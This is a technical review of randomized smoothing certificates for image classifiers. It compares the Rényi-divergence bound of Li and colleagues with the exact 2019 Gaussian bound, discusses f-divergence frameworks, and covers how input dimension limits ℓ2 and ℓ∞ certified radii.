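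Li et al. report a significant gain in certified accuracy from stability training with noise (STN) on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their published reply to Cohen and colleagues, they present this as a gain over Gaussian augmentation, the usual training on noisy images, but the plot's caption describes the weaker curve only as lacking stability training. One reviewer was surprised to read in the authors' response that STN could beat the method of Cohen and colleagues. This is consistent with the proof that the 2019 bound is optimal, because that bound gives the largest radius for a given p_A and p_B, and better training changes p_A and p_B. The same reviewer suggested using stability training with the 2019 bound.

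### Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues used small networks. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, followed by one fully connected layer of 128 units. The CIFAR-10 network had seven convolutional layers. The main noise levels were σ = 0.7 for MNIST and σ = 100/255 ≈ 0.39 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Li et al. compared STN with the strongest certified defence of the time, from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018). That method follows perturbations through the layers of the network to calculate an upper limit on the error that any allowed perturbation can cause, then trains the network to lower that limit. The guarantee involves no random votes, but the training restrains the network so strongly that many of its weights become zero. To recover some of the lost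 performance, Wong and colleagues also train a cascade, a sequence of networks that each learn only from the examples the earlier ones could not certify.

| Method | MNIST, certified at 1.58 | MNIST, no attack | CIFAR-10, certified at "36.00" | CIFAR-10, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, single network | 43.5% | 88.2% | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| Wong and colleagues, cascade | 74.6% | 81.4% | 58.7% | 68.8% |
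| Li and colleagues, STN | 69.0% | 98.9% | 65.6% | 80.5% |

On MNIST the cascade certified 5.6 percentage points more of the images than STN, but its ordinary accuracy, measured without an attack, was 17.5 points lower. On CIFAR-10 STN scored higher on both measures. Li and colleagues attribute the difference in ordinary accuracy to the training objective of Wong and colleagues, which depends on the attack size and lowers accuracy more as that size grows.

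The MNIST and CIFAR-10 radii are in different units. The MNIST radius of 1.58 fits the 0–1 scale, but the CIFAR-10 radius of 36.00 appears to be on the 0–255 scale, equivalent to 36/255 ≈ 0.14 on the 0–1 scale. A radius of 36 on the 0–1 scale would be about 92 times the noise level, and no realistic number of samples could certify that. A perturbation of size 0.14 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each coordinate by about two thirds of one brightness step. The MNIST perturbation is much larger and could turn two pixels from black to white. A reviewer complained that the metric was unclear, but the published version still gives 36.00 without a unit.

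The baseline figures for CIFAR-10 may be wrong. A cascade normally lowers natural accuracy, which is accuracy on unattacked images. In ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10 at size 2/255, Wong and colleagues found that a cascade raised their largest network's error on unattacked images from 31.7% to 35.9%, while lowering its certified error from 46.1% to 36.4%. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, however, the CIFAR-10 cascade has a higher natural accuracy than the single network, 68.8% against 61.2%. One of the NeurIPS reviewers could not find the baseline figures in the original paper and thought that the natural accuracy for CIFAR-10 was off by about 10 points. If the single network's natural accuracy was really about 71%, it would be higher than the cascade's, as expected, and STN's lead over the single network would shrink from 19 points to about 9, but the certified accuracies would not change.

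Another reviewer called the MNIST results well below the state of the art, citing a method that certified 92% of images at an ℓ∞ size of 0.3. The two results are not directly comparable because the guarantees cover different perturbations. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 lets an attacker change all 784 pixels by 0.3, which has an ℓ2 size of 8.4, but not change a single pixel from black to white. An ℓ2 limit of 1.4 allows the single-pixel change but not the change of 0.3 to every pixel.

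### Whether 100 samples are enough

Li and colleagues write that "a sample size of n = 100 is sufficient" in practice. They also report at least 51% accuracy on MNIST, with σ = 0.7, against any attack of ℓ2 size below 1.4. Both statements appear in the May 2019 and published versions, but they are hard to reconcile.

The certified radius is largest when all 100 votes on an image agree. With the Clopper–Pearson bounds and Bonferroni correction that Li and colleagues describe, each bound has an error allowance of 2.5%. The lower bound on p_A is then 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.964, and the upper bound on p_B is about 0.036. With the best order α, Theorem 2 gives a radius of 1.46σ, or 1.02 for σ = 0.7. The certified accuracy at a radius of 1.4 should therefore be zero.

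Reaching a radius of 1.4 takes about 490 unanimous votes. Even with a sharper formula, 100 votes would not be enough. If the whole 5% goes to p_A, 100 unanimous votes support only p_A ≥ 0.9705, for which the exact bound of 2019 gives a radius of 1.32.

For one network at one noise level, certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so the 69.0% at radius 1.58 is consistent with the 51% at radius 1.4 only if the network or the noise level was different. Certifying a radius of 1.58 would require roughly 1,160 unanimous votes at σ = 0.7, or a noise level of at least 1.08 with 100 votes.

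The simplest explanation is that Li and colleagues used more than 100 samples for the MNIST results. Their choice of confidence interval may also have contributed. The paper describes Clopper–Pearson bounds, but their code instructions call for MultinomialCI, a software package that calculates approximate confidence intervals for all the class shares together. An approximate interval can be too narrow when nearly all the votes agree, which would make the radius look larger than the sample supports.

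The CIFAR-10 result does not have this problem. A radius of 36/255 is only 0.36σ at the stated noise level, and 78 votes out of 100 are enough to certify it.

### ImageNet and the comparison with PixelDP

Wong and colleagues had not gone beyond CIFAR-10. STN requires only training on noisy images and running the trained network repeatedly, so Li and colleagues could apply it to ImageNet. The only earlier method they knew of with a non-trivial certificate on ImageNet was PixelDP. Li and colleagues moved the ImageNet experiment from the appendix to the main text after a reviewer called it a significant advance. The paper reports the experiment only as a plot of certified accuracy against radius, where STN's curve is above PixelDP's.

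The plot does not show how much of that advantage comes from the Rényi bound, because the STN network was also trained differently. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues plotted results with and without stability training, a reviewer concluded that most of the gain over PixelDP came from the training. The reviewer asked what would happen if PixelDP's formula were applied to the STN-trained network. Both formulas use the same votes, so this test would have separated the effect of the bound from that of the training, but the published paper does not report it for ImageNet.

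### Accuracy under real attacks

Li and colleagues also attacked their networks and compared the results with those of TRADES, a form of adversarial training that won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. TRADES penalises differences between a network's outputs on an image and on an adversarial version of it. The ℓ∞ attack was projected gradient descent, which changes the image in small steps and keeps it within the allowed distance. The ℓ2 attack was the Carlini–Wagner attack.

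Random noise can make a defence look stronger than it is by scrambling the gradients that attacks follow, a problem known as gradient masking. To reduce it, Li and colleagues averaged the gradient over many noise samples and assumed that the attacker knew σ. They also tried adversarial examples made for a different, adversarially trained network, so the examples did not depend on the defended network's gradients.

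STN was slightly less accurate than TRADES against small perturbations and more accurate against large ones, and it did best in the ℓ2 norm. Adding noise reduces accuracy somewhat regardless of the attack, and when the attack is weak, this loss outweighs the protection the noise gives. Li and colleagues remark that the ideal amount of noise would grow with the size of the attack, but nobody knows that size in advance.

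The reviewers were less convinced by the ℓ∞ results. For attacks of size 0.3 on MNIST, one reviewer read from the plot an accuracy of about 70% for STN and close to 100% for TRADES. The same reviewer argued that attacks borrowed from another network are not enough to rule out gradient masking, and asked for an attack with 1,000 steps and perhaps 20 random starting points. STN took much less computation to train, since TRADES has to construct adversarial examples throughout training. The reviewer estimated that TRADES needs roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. STN loses part of this advantage after training because it has to run the network many times to classify each image.

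Accuracy under attack was noticeably higher than certified accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that their bound might not be tight, or that stronger attacks might lower the measured accuracy. The exact bound of 2019 confirmed that theirs was not tight. Sampling must also account for some of the gap, because with 100 votes no CIFAR-10 image can have a certified radius above 0.57 at σ = 100/255, however robust the smoothed classifier is. Li and colleagues observed that certified accuracy falls to zero beyond some radius at each noise level and that this radius grows with σ, as expected if the number of votes limits the radius.

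## The exact bound of 2019 and what the Rényi bound loses

Cohen and colleagues considered all the base classifiers that give class A a share p_A of the votes at x and, without using a divergence, found the one that gives A the smallest share at x′. If A still wins at x′ with that classifier, it wins with all the others, including the network in use. This worst classifier is very simple, and it gives the largest radius one can certify from the class probabilities at x.

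### The worst classifier is a half-space

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and p_A is above one half. The attacker moves the input a distance L, from x to x′. A given noisy image z has one probability density when the noise is centred on x and another when it is centred on x′. For Gaussian noise with the same σ at both points, the second density divided by the first is

r(z) = exp[(uL − L²/2)/σ²],

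where u is the distance from x to z measured along the direction of the attack. The other N − 1 directions cancel. Images with a small u become rarer after the move, and images with a large u become more common.

The classifier that lowers A's share the most under the attack answers A on the images that the attack makes rarer by the largest factor, which are those with the smallest u. Because A must still have a share p_A at x, the classifier answers A on the region H where u ≤ c, with c chosen to give exactly that share. H is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and its boundary is perpendicular to the attack.

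No other region with probability p_A at x has a lower probability at x′ than H. Let S be the region where some other classifier answers A, also with probability p_A at x. Since S and H have the same probability at x, so do the part of S outside H and the part of H outside S. But r is higher everywhere in the part of S outside H than anywhere in the part of H outside S, so the part of S outside H has at least as much probability at x′. Adding the overlap between S and H to both parts shows that S has at least as much probability at x′ as H. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from 1933, which was originally used to identify the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

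The rest takes place in one dimension. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard bell-curve variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. At x, u has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which gives c = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At x′ the mean of u is L, so the worst classifier gives A the share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ).

This is above one half exactly when L < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 1.16, compared with 0.95 from the Rényi certificate.

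### Why no larger radius is possible

For any L above this radius, the half-space classifier is a counterexample, because it gives A exactly the share p_A at x and less than half at x′. Someone who knows only p_A cannot rule out that the network is such a classifier. The boundary can face in any direction, so the same holds for every perturbation longer than the radius, and the region that p_A can certify is exactly a ball.

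With more than two classes, the worst case has two half-spaces at opposite ends of the attack direction. A occupies the end that loses probability and the runner-up occupies the end that gains it. At x′ the leader has at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ), and the runner-up has at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + L/σ). The two are equal at

L = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which is the general form of the exact radius. It is tight as long as p_A + p_B is at most 1, so that the half-spaces don't overlap, and there are enough other classes to fill the gap between them without any exceeding p_B. The leader with 40% of the votes and no rival above 10%, which the Rényi certificate covers to 0.46σ, gets 0.51σ.

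A tight bound can still be far too cautious for a particular network. For a two-class linear base classifier, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. But another classifier might return B when a single coordinate lies in a short interval around its clean value, and A everywhere else. If B has 46% of the votes at x, no perturbation can raise that share, because the interval is already where the noise is densest. A therefore wins at every distance, yet the certified radius at p_A = 0.54 is only 0.10σ.

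### How the three bounds compare

Cohen and colleagues plot the exact radius against the two earlier ones as p_A varies, with p_B = 1 − p_A, and derive all three in the same notation in an appendix. They call theirs "much larger" than PixelDP's and "moderately larger" than that of Li and colleagues. The formulas give these values:

| p_A | PixelDP | Rényi, best order | Exact | Rényi as a share of exact |
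|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14σ | 0.42σ | 0.52σ | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.39σ | 1.03σ | 1.28σ | 81% |
| 0.99 | 0.55σ | 1.91σ | 2.33σ | 82% |
| 0.999 | 0.57σ | 2.58σ | 3.09σ | 83% |

The appendix misprints the exponent of the generalised mean in the Rényi formula as 1 − α instead of 1/(1 − α). The printed version would certify an unlimited radius at p_A = 0.99, because its value keeps growing with α. The plotted curve lies below the exact one, so it must come from the correct formula.

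The Rényi radius is about a fifth smaller than the exact radius over the whole practical range. Just above p_A = 0.5, the ratio of the two is √(2/π), or 0.798, at every order α. The ratio approaches 1 as p_A approaches 1, but so slowly that with 100,000 unanimous votes and the usual error allowance of 0.1%, the Rényi radius is still about 3.2σ, compared with about 3.8σ for the exact radius.

The loss looks larger when measured in computation. Certifying a radius of 1.91σ requires p_A = 0.99 with the Rényi bound but only 0.972 with the exact one. If the votes are unanimous and the error allowance is the same, establishing these values takes about 690 noisy runs for the Rényi bound and 240 for the exact one.

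### Where the Rényi bound loses

Both halves of the Rényi certificate are exact. Lemma 1 gives the smallest divergence at which the winner can change, and αL²/(2σ²) is the divergence between the two noisy images. The certificate becomes loose when the proof combines them, because it assumes that the divergence between the vote distributions could be as large as the divergence between the images.

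For p_A = 0.99, the Rényi certificate reaches its limit at a move of 1.91σ. At the best order, 1.4, the divergence between the two distributions of noisy images is 2.55, exactly what is needed to turn a 99-to-1 vote into an even split. But no classifier produces that split at this distance. The worst case, a half-space, still gives A 66% of the votes at x′, and the divergence between its votes at x and x′ is only 1.66. About a third of the divergence is lost when the classifier reduces images to classes.

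Some loss at that step is unavoidable with Gaussian noise. A classifier preserves the whole Rényi divergence only if the density ratio r(z) is constant within each class. For two shifted Gaussians, the ratio changes continuously along the attack direction, so a finite number of classes must average over different ratios. A limit on the divergence therefore allows more vote distributions than shifted Gaussians can produce. Combining the orders does not remove these extra distributions, since the even split satisfies the limit at every α when L is 1.91σ.

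Laplace noise avoids this loss. For a shift in one coordinate, its density ratio is constant beyond the shifted centre, and the worst classifier places B exactly there. The Rényi divergence of order infinity depends only on the largest ratio, which is the same for the votes as for the noise, so the two-class ℓ1 bound of Li and colleagues is tight even though their ℓ2 bound is not.

### Certificates from other divergences

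The Rényi divergence can be swapped for another measure. Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, gave a general treatment. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(Q‖P) = Σ p_i f(q_i/p_i),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The choice f(r) = r^α − 1 gives a quantity that rises and falls with the Rényi divergence of order α, so a limit on one is a limit on the other.

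The framework replaces the distributions an attacker can produce with a larger set, all distributions within some f-divergence of the original noise. It then searches this set for the distribution that is worst for the leading class. *CRFL* (2021), which restates the method, notes that convex optimization solves this problem efficiently. If the leading class still wins under the worst distribution, it also wins against the real attacker, because the set contains every distribution the attacker can produce. How loose the resulting guarantee is depends on how many distributions the set contains that the attacker cannot produce.

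For the exact bound, the right choice is the hockey-stick divergence, named after the shape of its function f(r) = max(r − λ, 0), which is flat up to λ and then rises in a straight line:

E_λ(Q‖P) = Σ max(q_i − λp_i, 0), for λ ≥ 1.

With p_A = 0.99 and λ = 15, class B can win only if its share rises from 0.01 to at least 0.5, which requires a divergence of at least 0.5 − 15 × 0.01 = 0.35. Two Gaussians with the same σ reach that value when they are 2.33σ apart, which is the exact radius. This bound loses nothing because the divergence adds up the excess across the region where the density ratio is above λ, and for shifted Gaussians that region is a half-space. A classifier that splits the images along the same boundary has the same divergence between its votes.

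The best λ is exp(Φ⁻¹(p_A)²/2), which is 1.15 at p_A = 0.7, 2.3 at 0.9 and about 118 at 0.999, so recovering the exact radius at every p_A requires the whole family of hockey-stick divergences. At λ = 1 the hockey-stick divergence is the total variation distance, which for two classes certifies 0.51σ at p_A = 0.7, 1.05σ at 0.9 and 1.32σ at 0.99. This radius is nearly exact for close votes, slightly better than the Rényi bound at 0.9 and much worse at 0.99. Hayes (2020) describes the same pattern in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* and proves that the Rényi radius is always larger than the chi-squared radius, because using the chi-squared divergence is equivalent to fixing the Rényi order at 2 instead of choosing the best one.

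PixelDP already used a hockey-stick divergence, since the differential privacy inequality with parameters ε and δ means that the hockey-stick divergence with λ = e^ε is at most δ. But PixelDP's formula for Gaussian noise is limited to ε ≤ 1, and is rough even in that range, so it does not cover λ = 15, which corresponds to ε = 2.7.

Rényi and Kullback–Leibler divergences are easier to calculate than hockey-stick divergences because they add up over independent coordinates. With equal Gaussian noise in every coordinate, hockey-stick divergences are still easy to calculate, because the density ratio depends only on position along the direction of the attack. Other noise can make the calculation hard, because the region where the density ratio exceeds λ can have a complicated shape in thousands of dimensions.

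*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* reports that the framework covers the earlier privacy and divergence methods and matches the Neyman–Pearson bound "in a certain limit", but that its radii are too loose in practice for noise other than Gaussian. This judgement rests on a comparison on Laplace noise with networks trained in the same way, and it applies to certificates based on the class probabilities alone. Dvijotham and colleagues also have a version that collects further statistics about the base classifier. It can certify more than any bound based on p_A and p_B, but takes roughly 100 times the computation.

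### The reply from Li and colleagues

In the published version of their paper, Li and colleagues accept that the 2019 bound improves on theirs in the ℓ2 norm and name three contributions of their own: stability training, tests against real attacks, and the ℓ1 certificate.

Stability training is the part of the 2018 method that holds up best, because it works with any bound. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* later added it to networks already trained on noisy images, using uniform noise and an exact ℓ1 bound. At an ℓ1 radius of 4, certified accuracy rose from 25% to 39% on ImageNet and from 18% to 28% on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.5, it rose by 5 percentage points on ImageNet and did not improve on CIFAR-10. This comparison isolates the effect of stability training better than the 2018 plot does, because the networks without it were also trained on noisy images.

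Li and colleagues' point about attacks is weaker. The ICML 2019 version of Cohen and colleagues' paper includes an evaluation against real attacks, although Li and colleagues write that there was none. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier beyond its certified radius, using a method that follows Li and colleagues' 2018 paper, and sometimes succeeded. They wanted to see how far outside the certified ball a prediction starts to fail. Unlike Li and colleagues, they did not compare their method with adversarial training. But Li and colleagues' attack results are for a network with noise and a vote, and they hold whichever formula certifies that classifier, so they don't support choosing the Rényi bound over the exact one.

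Li and colleagues argue that the 2019 analysis is hard to extend to the ℓ1 norm because it requires noise that is the same in every direction. The half-space argument does require such noise, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma works for any two densities. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019), presented at the same conference as Li and colleagues' paper, extended exact guarantees to broad classes of distributions, including discrete ones. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* gives one formula for Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. If the noise coordinates are independent and share a symmetric density whose logarithm is concave, the tight ℓ1 radius for two classes is the value below which a single coordinate's noise falls with probability p_A.

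At p_A = 0.7, with the same standard deviation σ for each type of noise, this formula gives an ℓ1 radius of 0.36σ for Laplace noise, 0.52σ for Gaussian and 0.69σ for uniform. At p_A = 0.99 the order reverses, and the radii are 2.77σ for Laplace, 2.33σ for Gaussian and 1.70σ for uniform. Li and colleagues were early with a correct and tight ℓ1 result, but the approach they called hard to extend soon produced the same result and many others.

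### Certified accuracy with the exact bound

Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images and certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images. They used σ from 0.12 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.25 to 1.00 on ImageNet. The table gives the best certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 49% |
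| 1.0 | 22% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 29% |
| 2.0 | not reported | 19% |
| 3.0 | not reported | 12% |

No single classifier achieves every result in a column, because the best noise level changes with the radius. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00, which the largest radii require, lowered ordinary accuracy from 77% to 47% on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 44% on ImageNet. The paper's summary table lists σ = 0.50 for the 19% ImageNet result at radius 2, but 100,000 votes can certify a radius of at most about 1.9 at that noise level, and the full results attribute the 19% to σ = 1.00.

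These figures can't be compared directly with the 65.6% that Li and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10, which was for a radius of about 0.14 and a network with seven convolutional layers instead of 110. Cohen and colleagues made the comparison that the 2018 work lacked by applying all three formulas to one ImageNet network at σ = 0.25, so that only the bound differed. The exact bound certified the most images. They also applied smoothing to the same small network that Wong and colleagues had used for their layer-by-layer method. Smoothing certified more CIFAR-10 images than that method at all but the smallest radii.

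Using such a classifier takes much less computation than certifying it. With 100 noisy runs, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds and was correct 65% of the time. In 12% of cases the vote was too close and the procedure abstained. The smoothed classifier would have got most of those images wrong anyway, so abstaining reduced accuracy only slightly. An attacker can exploit abstention, though, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius may leave the right class so narrowly ahead that the procedure abstains most of the time.

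Later in 2019, Hadi Salman and co-authors raised certified accuracy above that year's earlier results by changing only the training. They used adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier in place of plain noise. They kept the same formula for the radius, since no better one exists for these probabilities.

### How researchers regard Rényi certificates now

For Gaussian noise with the same σ everywhere, there is no longer a reason to compute the Rényi radius. The exact formula uses the same three numbers, is simpler, requires no search over α and never gives a smaller radius. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) list differential privacy, the Rényi divergence and worst-case analysis as the ways to certify a smoothed classifier, and call worst-case analysis "the most performant". The formula they print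 is the exact radius of 2019.

They also point out that, even with a sharper bound, a large certified radius does not show that an image is clean. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and an input that an attacker has already altered can have a large certified radius too.

Divergence certificates remain useful where the worst classifier is hard to find. Zheng and colleagues built their 2020 framework on the Rényi divergence without fixing the type of noise. *CRFL* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence when many participants train a shared model and some may try to plant a hidden trigger in it. It adds noise to the model's weights instead of the input, and the divergence gives a closed-form certificate.

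## How input dimension matters when every input gets the same noise

When the noise strength is constant, the certified ℓ2 radius does not depend on the input dimension N, but the ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Changing the noise distribution does not change that rate. The "curse of dimensionality" often attributed to randomized smoothing therefore applies here to ℓ∞ perturbations but not to ℓ2 ones. With Gaussian noise, the ℓ2 radius shrinks at the same rate only if σ itself decreases as N grows, although a 2021 bound appears to show this decline more generally.

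### Image resolution and the ℓ2 radius

An ℓ2 radius that does not depend on N can look like a stronger guarantee than it is, because a fixed radius means less in a larger image. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 1, spread evenly, changes each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 4.6 brightness steps out of 255, but each coordinate of a 224 × 224 ImageNet image by only 0.66 of a step.

Cohen and colleagues answer that larger images tolerate more noise, and they prove it for one construction. Take a smoothed classifier for small images with noise level σ. To use it on images with twice the side length, average each 2 × 2 block of pixels into one pixel. If the noise on the large image has level 2σ, averaging four independent noise values reduces it to σ. The base classifier then receives the same noisy small images as before, so the votes are the same. Since the noise level has doubled, the certified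 radius doubles too.

The large image also has four times as many coordinates, so changing each by a given amount requires a perturbation with twice the ℓ2 norm. The doubled radius therefore covers the same change per pixel as the original, so higher resolution doesn't change robustness by this measure.

The argument relies on neighbouring pixels repeating each other, so it does not apply to inputs whose extra coordinates carry separate information. The radius formula alone can't determine the effect of dimension, because p_A depends on the classifier and the data. Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit is modest in practice. ImageNet pictures have seven times the side length of CIFAR-10 pictures, so the argument implies that σ = 3.5 on ImageNet would correspond to σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but the highest level they tried was 1.00. Between σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.00, accuracy fell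 by 34% of its value on ImageNet and by 39% on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough, since ImageNet has 100 times as many classes.

The Rényi radius can remain independent of the input dimension even when a filter distorts the noise. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, study systems that discard some of the noisy copies before the vote. Computing a class's share of the remaining votes involves dividing by the chance that a copy survives, which changes as the input moves. Putting that share into the exact formula can therefore certify a radius that is too large. The Rényi bound still works if the variance of the surviving noise is at most Λσ² in every direction, wherever the input moves. The radius is then the usual one divided by √Λ.

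Their example filter keeps a noisy copy only if its position along one learned direction falls within a certain range. The range is narrow enough to keep the variance along that direction below σ², and the filter doesn't change the other N − 1 directions, so Λ = 1 for any N. They tested it at σ = 0.25 on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for the CIFAR-10 classes. At radius 0.5, the Rényi bound certified 381 images. The exact formula, with votes counted as a share of all copies, including the discarded ones, certified none. Ordinary smoothing without the filter certified 529, so the filter did not help.

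### The ℓ∞ norm

An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets an attacker change each of the N coordinates by ε, which gives a perturbation of ℓ2 size ε√N. A certified ℓ2 radius R therefore covers all ℓ∞ perturbations up to R/√N. The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes. For p of 2 or more, the certificate covers ℓp perturbations up to R/N^(1/2 − 1/p), where the divisor is 1 at p = 2 and approaches √N as p grows.

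For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the Rényi radius of about 0.95 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.95/55.4 ≈ 0.017, or 4.4 brightness steps out of 255. The exact radius of 1.16 becomes 5.4 steps. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) write in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that attacks of 8 and 16 steps have received significant attention in computer vision. Eight steps on every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image have an ℓ2 size of 1.74, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% of images at a radius of 1.5. On ImageNet, eight steps have an ℓ2 size of 12.2. At σ = 1.00, the highest noise level Cohen and colleagues used, 100,000 votes can certify a radius of at most 3.8.

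With Gaussian noise, dividing the ℓ2 radius R by √N gives the largest ℓ∞ radius one can certify from the class probabilities alone. The exact analysis of 2019 showed that the region certifiable from these probabilities is a ball. The largest cube that fits inside a ball of radius R extends R/√N along each coordinate, and its corners touch the ball's surface. A half-space classifier whose boundary is tangent to the ball at one of those corners changes its prediction just beyond that corner. Certifying a larger ℓ∞ radius therefore requires either a different kind of noise or more information about the classifier.

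### Other noise distributions

In 2020 several groups showed that changing the noise distribution does not help much. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues considered noise drawn independently for each of the N coordinates from the same symmetric distribution, with standard deviation σ. They chose a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. The noise in this sum has standard deviation σ√N, because variances add. An attacker who moves every coordinate by ε moves the sum by Nε, which is ε√N/σ standard deviations. A change of order σ/√N per coordinate is therefore enough to alter the vote, whatever the shape of the distribution.

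Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability any distribution can place far from its mean, turns this into a bound. For p_A of at least one half, no certificate from p_A and p_B can have an ℓp radius above

σ / (2√2 · N^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the largest possible ℓ∞ radius is 7.07σ/√N, compared with 2.33σ/√N for Gaussian noise. A better noise distribution could at most triple the Gaussian radius, to about 16 brightness steps in the CIFAR-10 example. The bound gets looser as p_A approaches 1, so Kumar and colleagues derived a second bound for a family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. At p_A = 0.999, this bound limits the gain over Gaussian noise to a factor of 3.4.

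Uniform noise gives radii well below these bounds. Its ℓp radius is less than 2√3σ/N^(1 − 1/p), however high p_A is. This limit doesn't depend on N in the ℓ1 norm, consistent with the good ℓ1 results for uniform noise, but it falls as 1/√N in the ℓ2 norm. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 radius is below 0.032, compared with 1.16 for Gaussian noise at p_A = 0.99. Uniform noise doesn't make up for this with better accuracy, since the shape of the noise had almost no effect on how often the base classifier was right at a given σ in Kumar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

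Blum and colleagues dropped the requirement that coordinates be independent. They asked how strong the noise must be to guarantee an ℓ∞ radius R for every possible base classifier, at all inputs where p_A exceeds p_B by more than a gap G. Such a guarantee is possible only if the noise distribution hardly changes under any allowed shift. More precisely, the total variation distance between the original and shifted noise can be at most G. On a line, a distribution that hardly changes under a shift must spread over many times the length of that shift. The longest shifts that the ℓ∞ limit allows have ℓ2 length R√N, and Blum and colleagues found at least N/2 of them at right angles to each other. The noise has to spread along each one, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths add up. The average squared noise per coordinate must therefore be at least

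(R²N/800) · (1 − G)/G².

For a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the variance has to grow linearly with N. Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √N gives the same growth, so Blum and colleagues call that conversion almost optimal, but their result doesn't settle the constant factor. For a radius of eight brightness steps and a gap of 0.5, their bound requires a noise level of at least 0.087 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet, while Gaussian noise needs 2.6 and 18, about 30 times as much in both cases. At these probabilities, Gaussian noise is within a factor of about 2 of Kumar and colleagues' bound, so a large improvement could come only from noise that is correlated or unequal across coordinates.

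Blum and colleagues conclude that in high dimensions the noise will eventually drown out the useful information in an image. This holds when the additional coordinates do not make the image easier to recognise under noise, but it does not follow from higher resolution alone. In the averaging construction, N and the variance that the image tolerates both grow by a factor of four, which is exactly the rate their theorem requires.

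*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* gives the most general limit: when N is large, class probabilities under noise cannot certify non-trivial accuracy beyond an ℓp radius of order min(1, N^(1/p − 1/2)). For ℓ∞, this is again 1/√N. The limit holds for every noise distribution, even if a different one is chosen for each input. The paper notes that Blum and colleagues show only that the noise must be large, which is indirect evidence that the classifier will be poor.

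Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using the Rényi divergence. They asked how large the noise must be to bound D_α/α at every order, which is enough to apply the 2018 certificate. In both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, Gaussian noise came within a factor of order √(log N) of the minimum. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* objects that this is a non-standard notion of robustness. A classifier can be robust in the ordinary sense without satisfying it, so the result limits Rényi certificates but not smoothing in general.

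In 2020, Hayes also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to prove a limit for a class of distributions that includes the generalised Gaussians. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) say that this bound is loose because of the divergence it uses, and that the bound from Kumar and colleagues is tighter.

### The 2021 bound on the ℓ2 radius

None of these results gives a decline with N in the ℓ2 norm for Gaussian noise. In 2021, however, Wu and co-authors published an ℓ2 bound that contains the factor 5/√N. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, quote it in this form:

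radius < (5/√N) · Ψ⁻¹( p_A / (1 − 5·10⁻⁷) ).

Here Ψ(r) is the probability that the noise vector has ℓ2 length below r, so Ψ⁻¹ maps a probability to a length. Xia and colleagues conclude that the limit on the certified ℓ2 radius falls as 1/√N.

For Gaussian noise with fixed σ, the bound does not shrink toward zero as the input dimension N grows, because Ψ⁻¹ grows at the same rate as √N. The squared length of the noise is a sum of N squared values with mean σ² each, so the length is close to σ√N and varies little. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the typical length is 27.7, and 99% of noise vectors are shorter than 28.5. Since √N is 55.4, the bound at p_A = 0.99 is 5 × 28.5/55.4 ≈ 2.57, or 5.15σ. The same calculation gives 5.29σ for MNIST and 5.02σ for ImageNet. The bound approaches 5σ as N grows and never falls below it.

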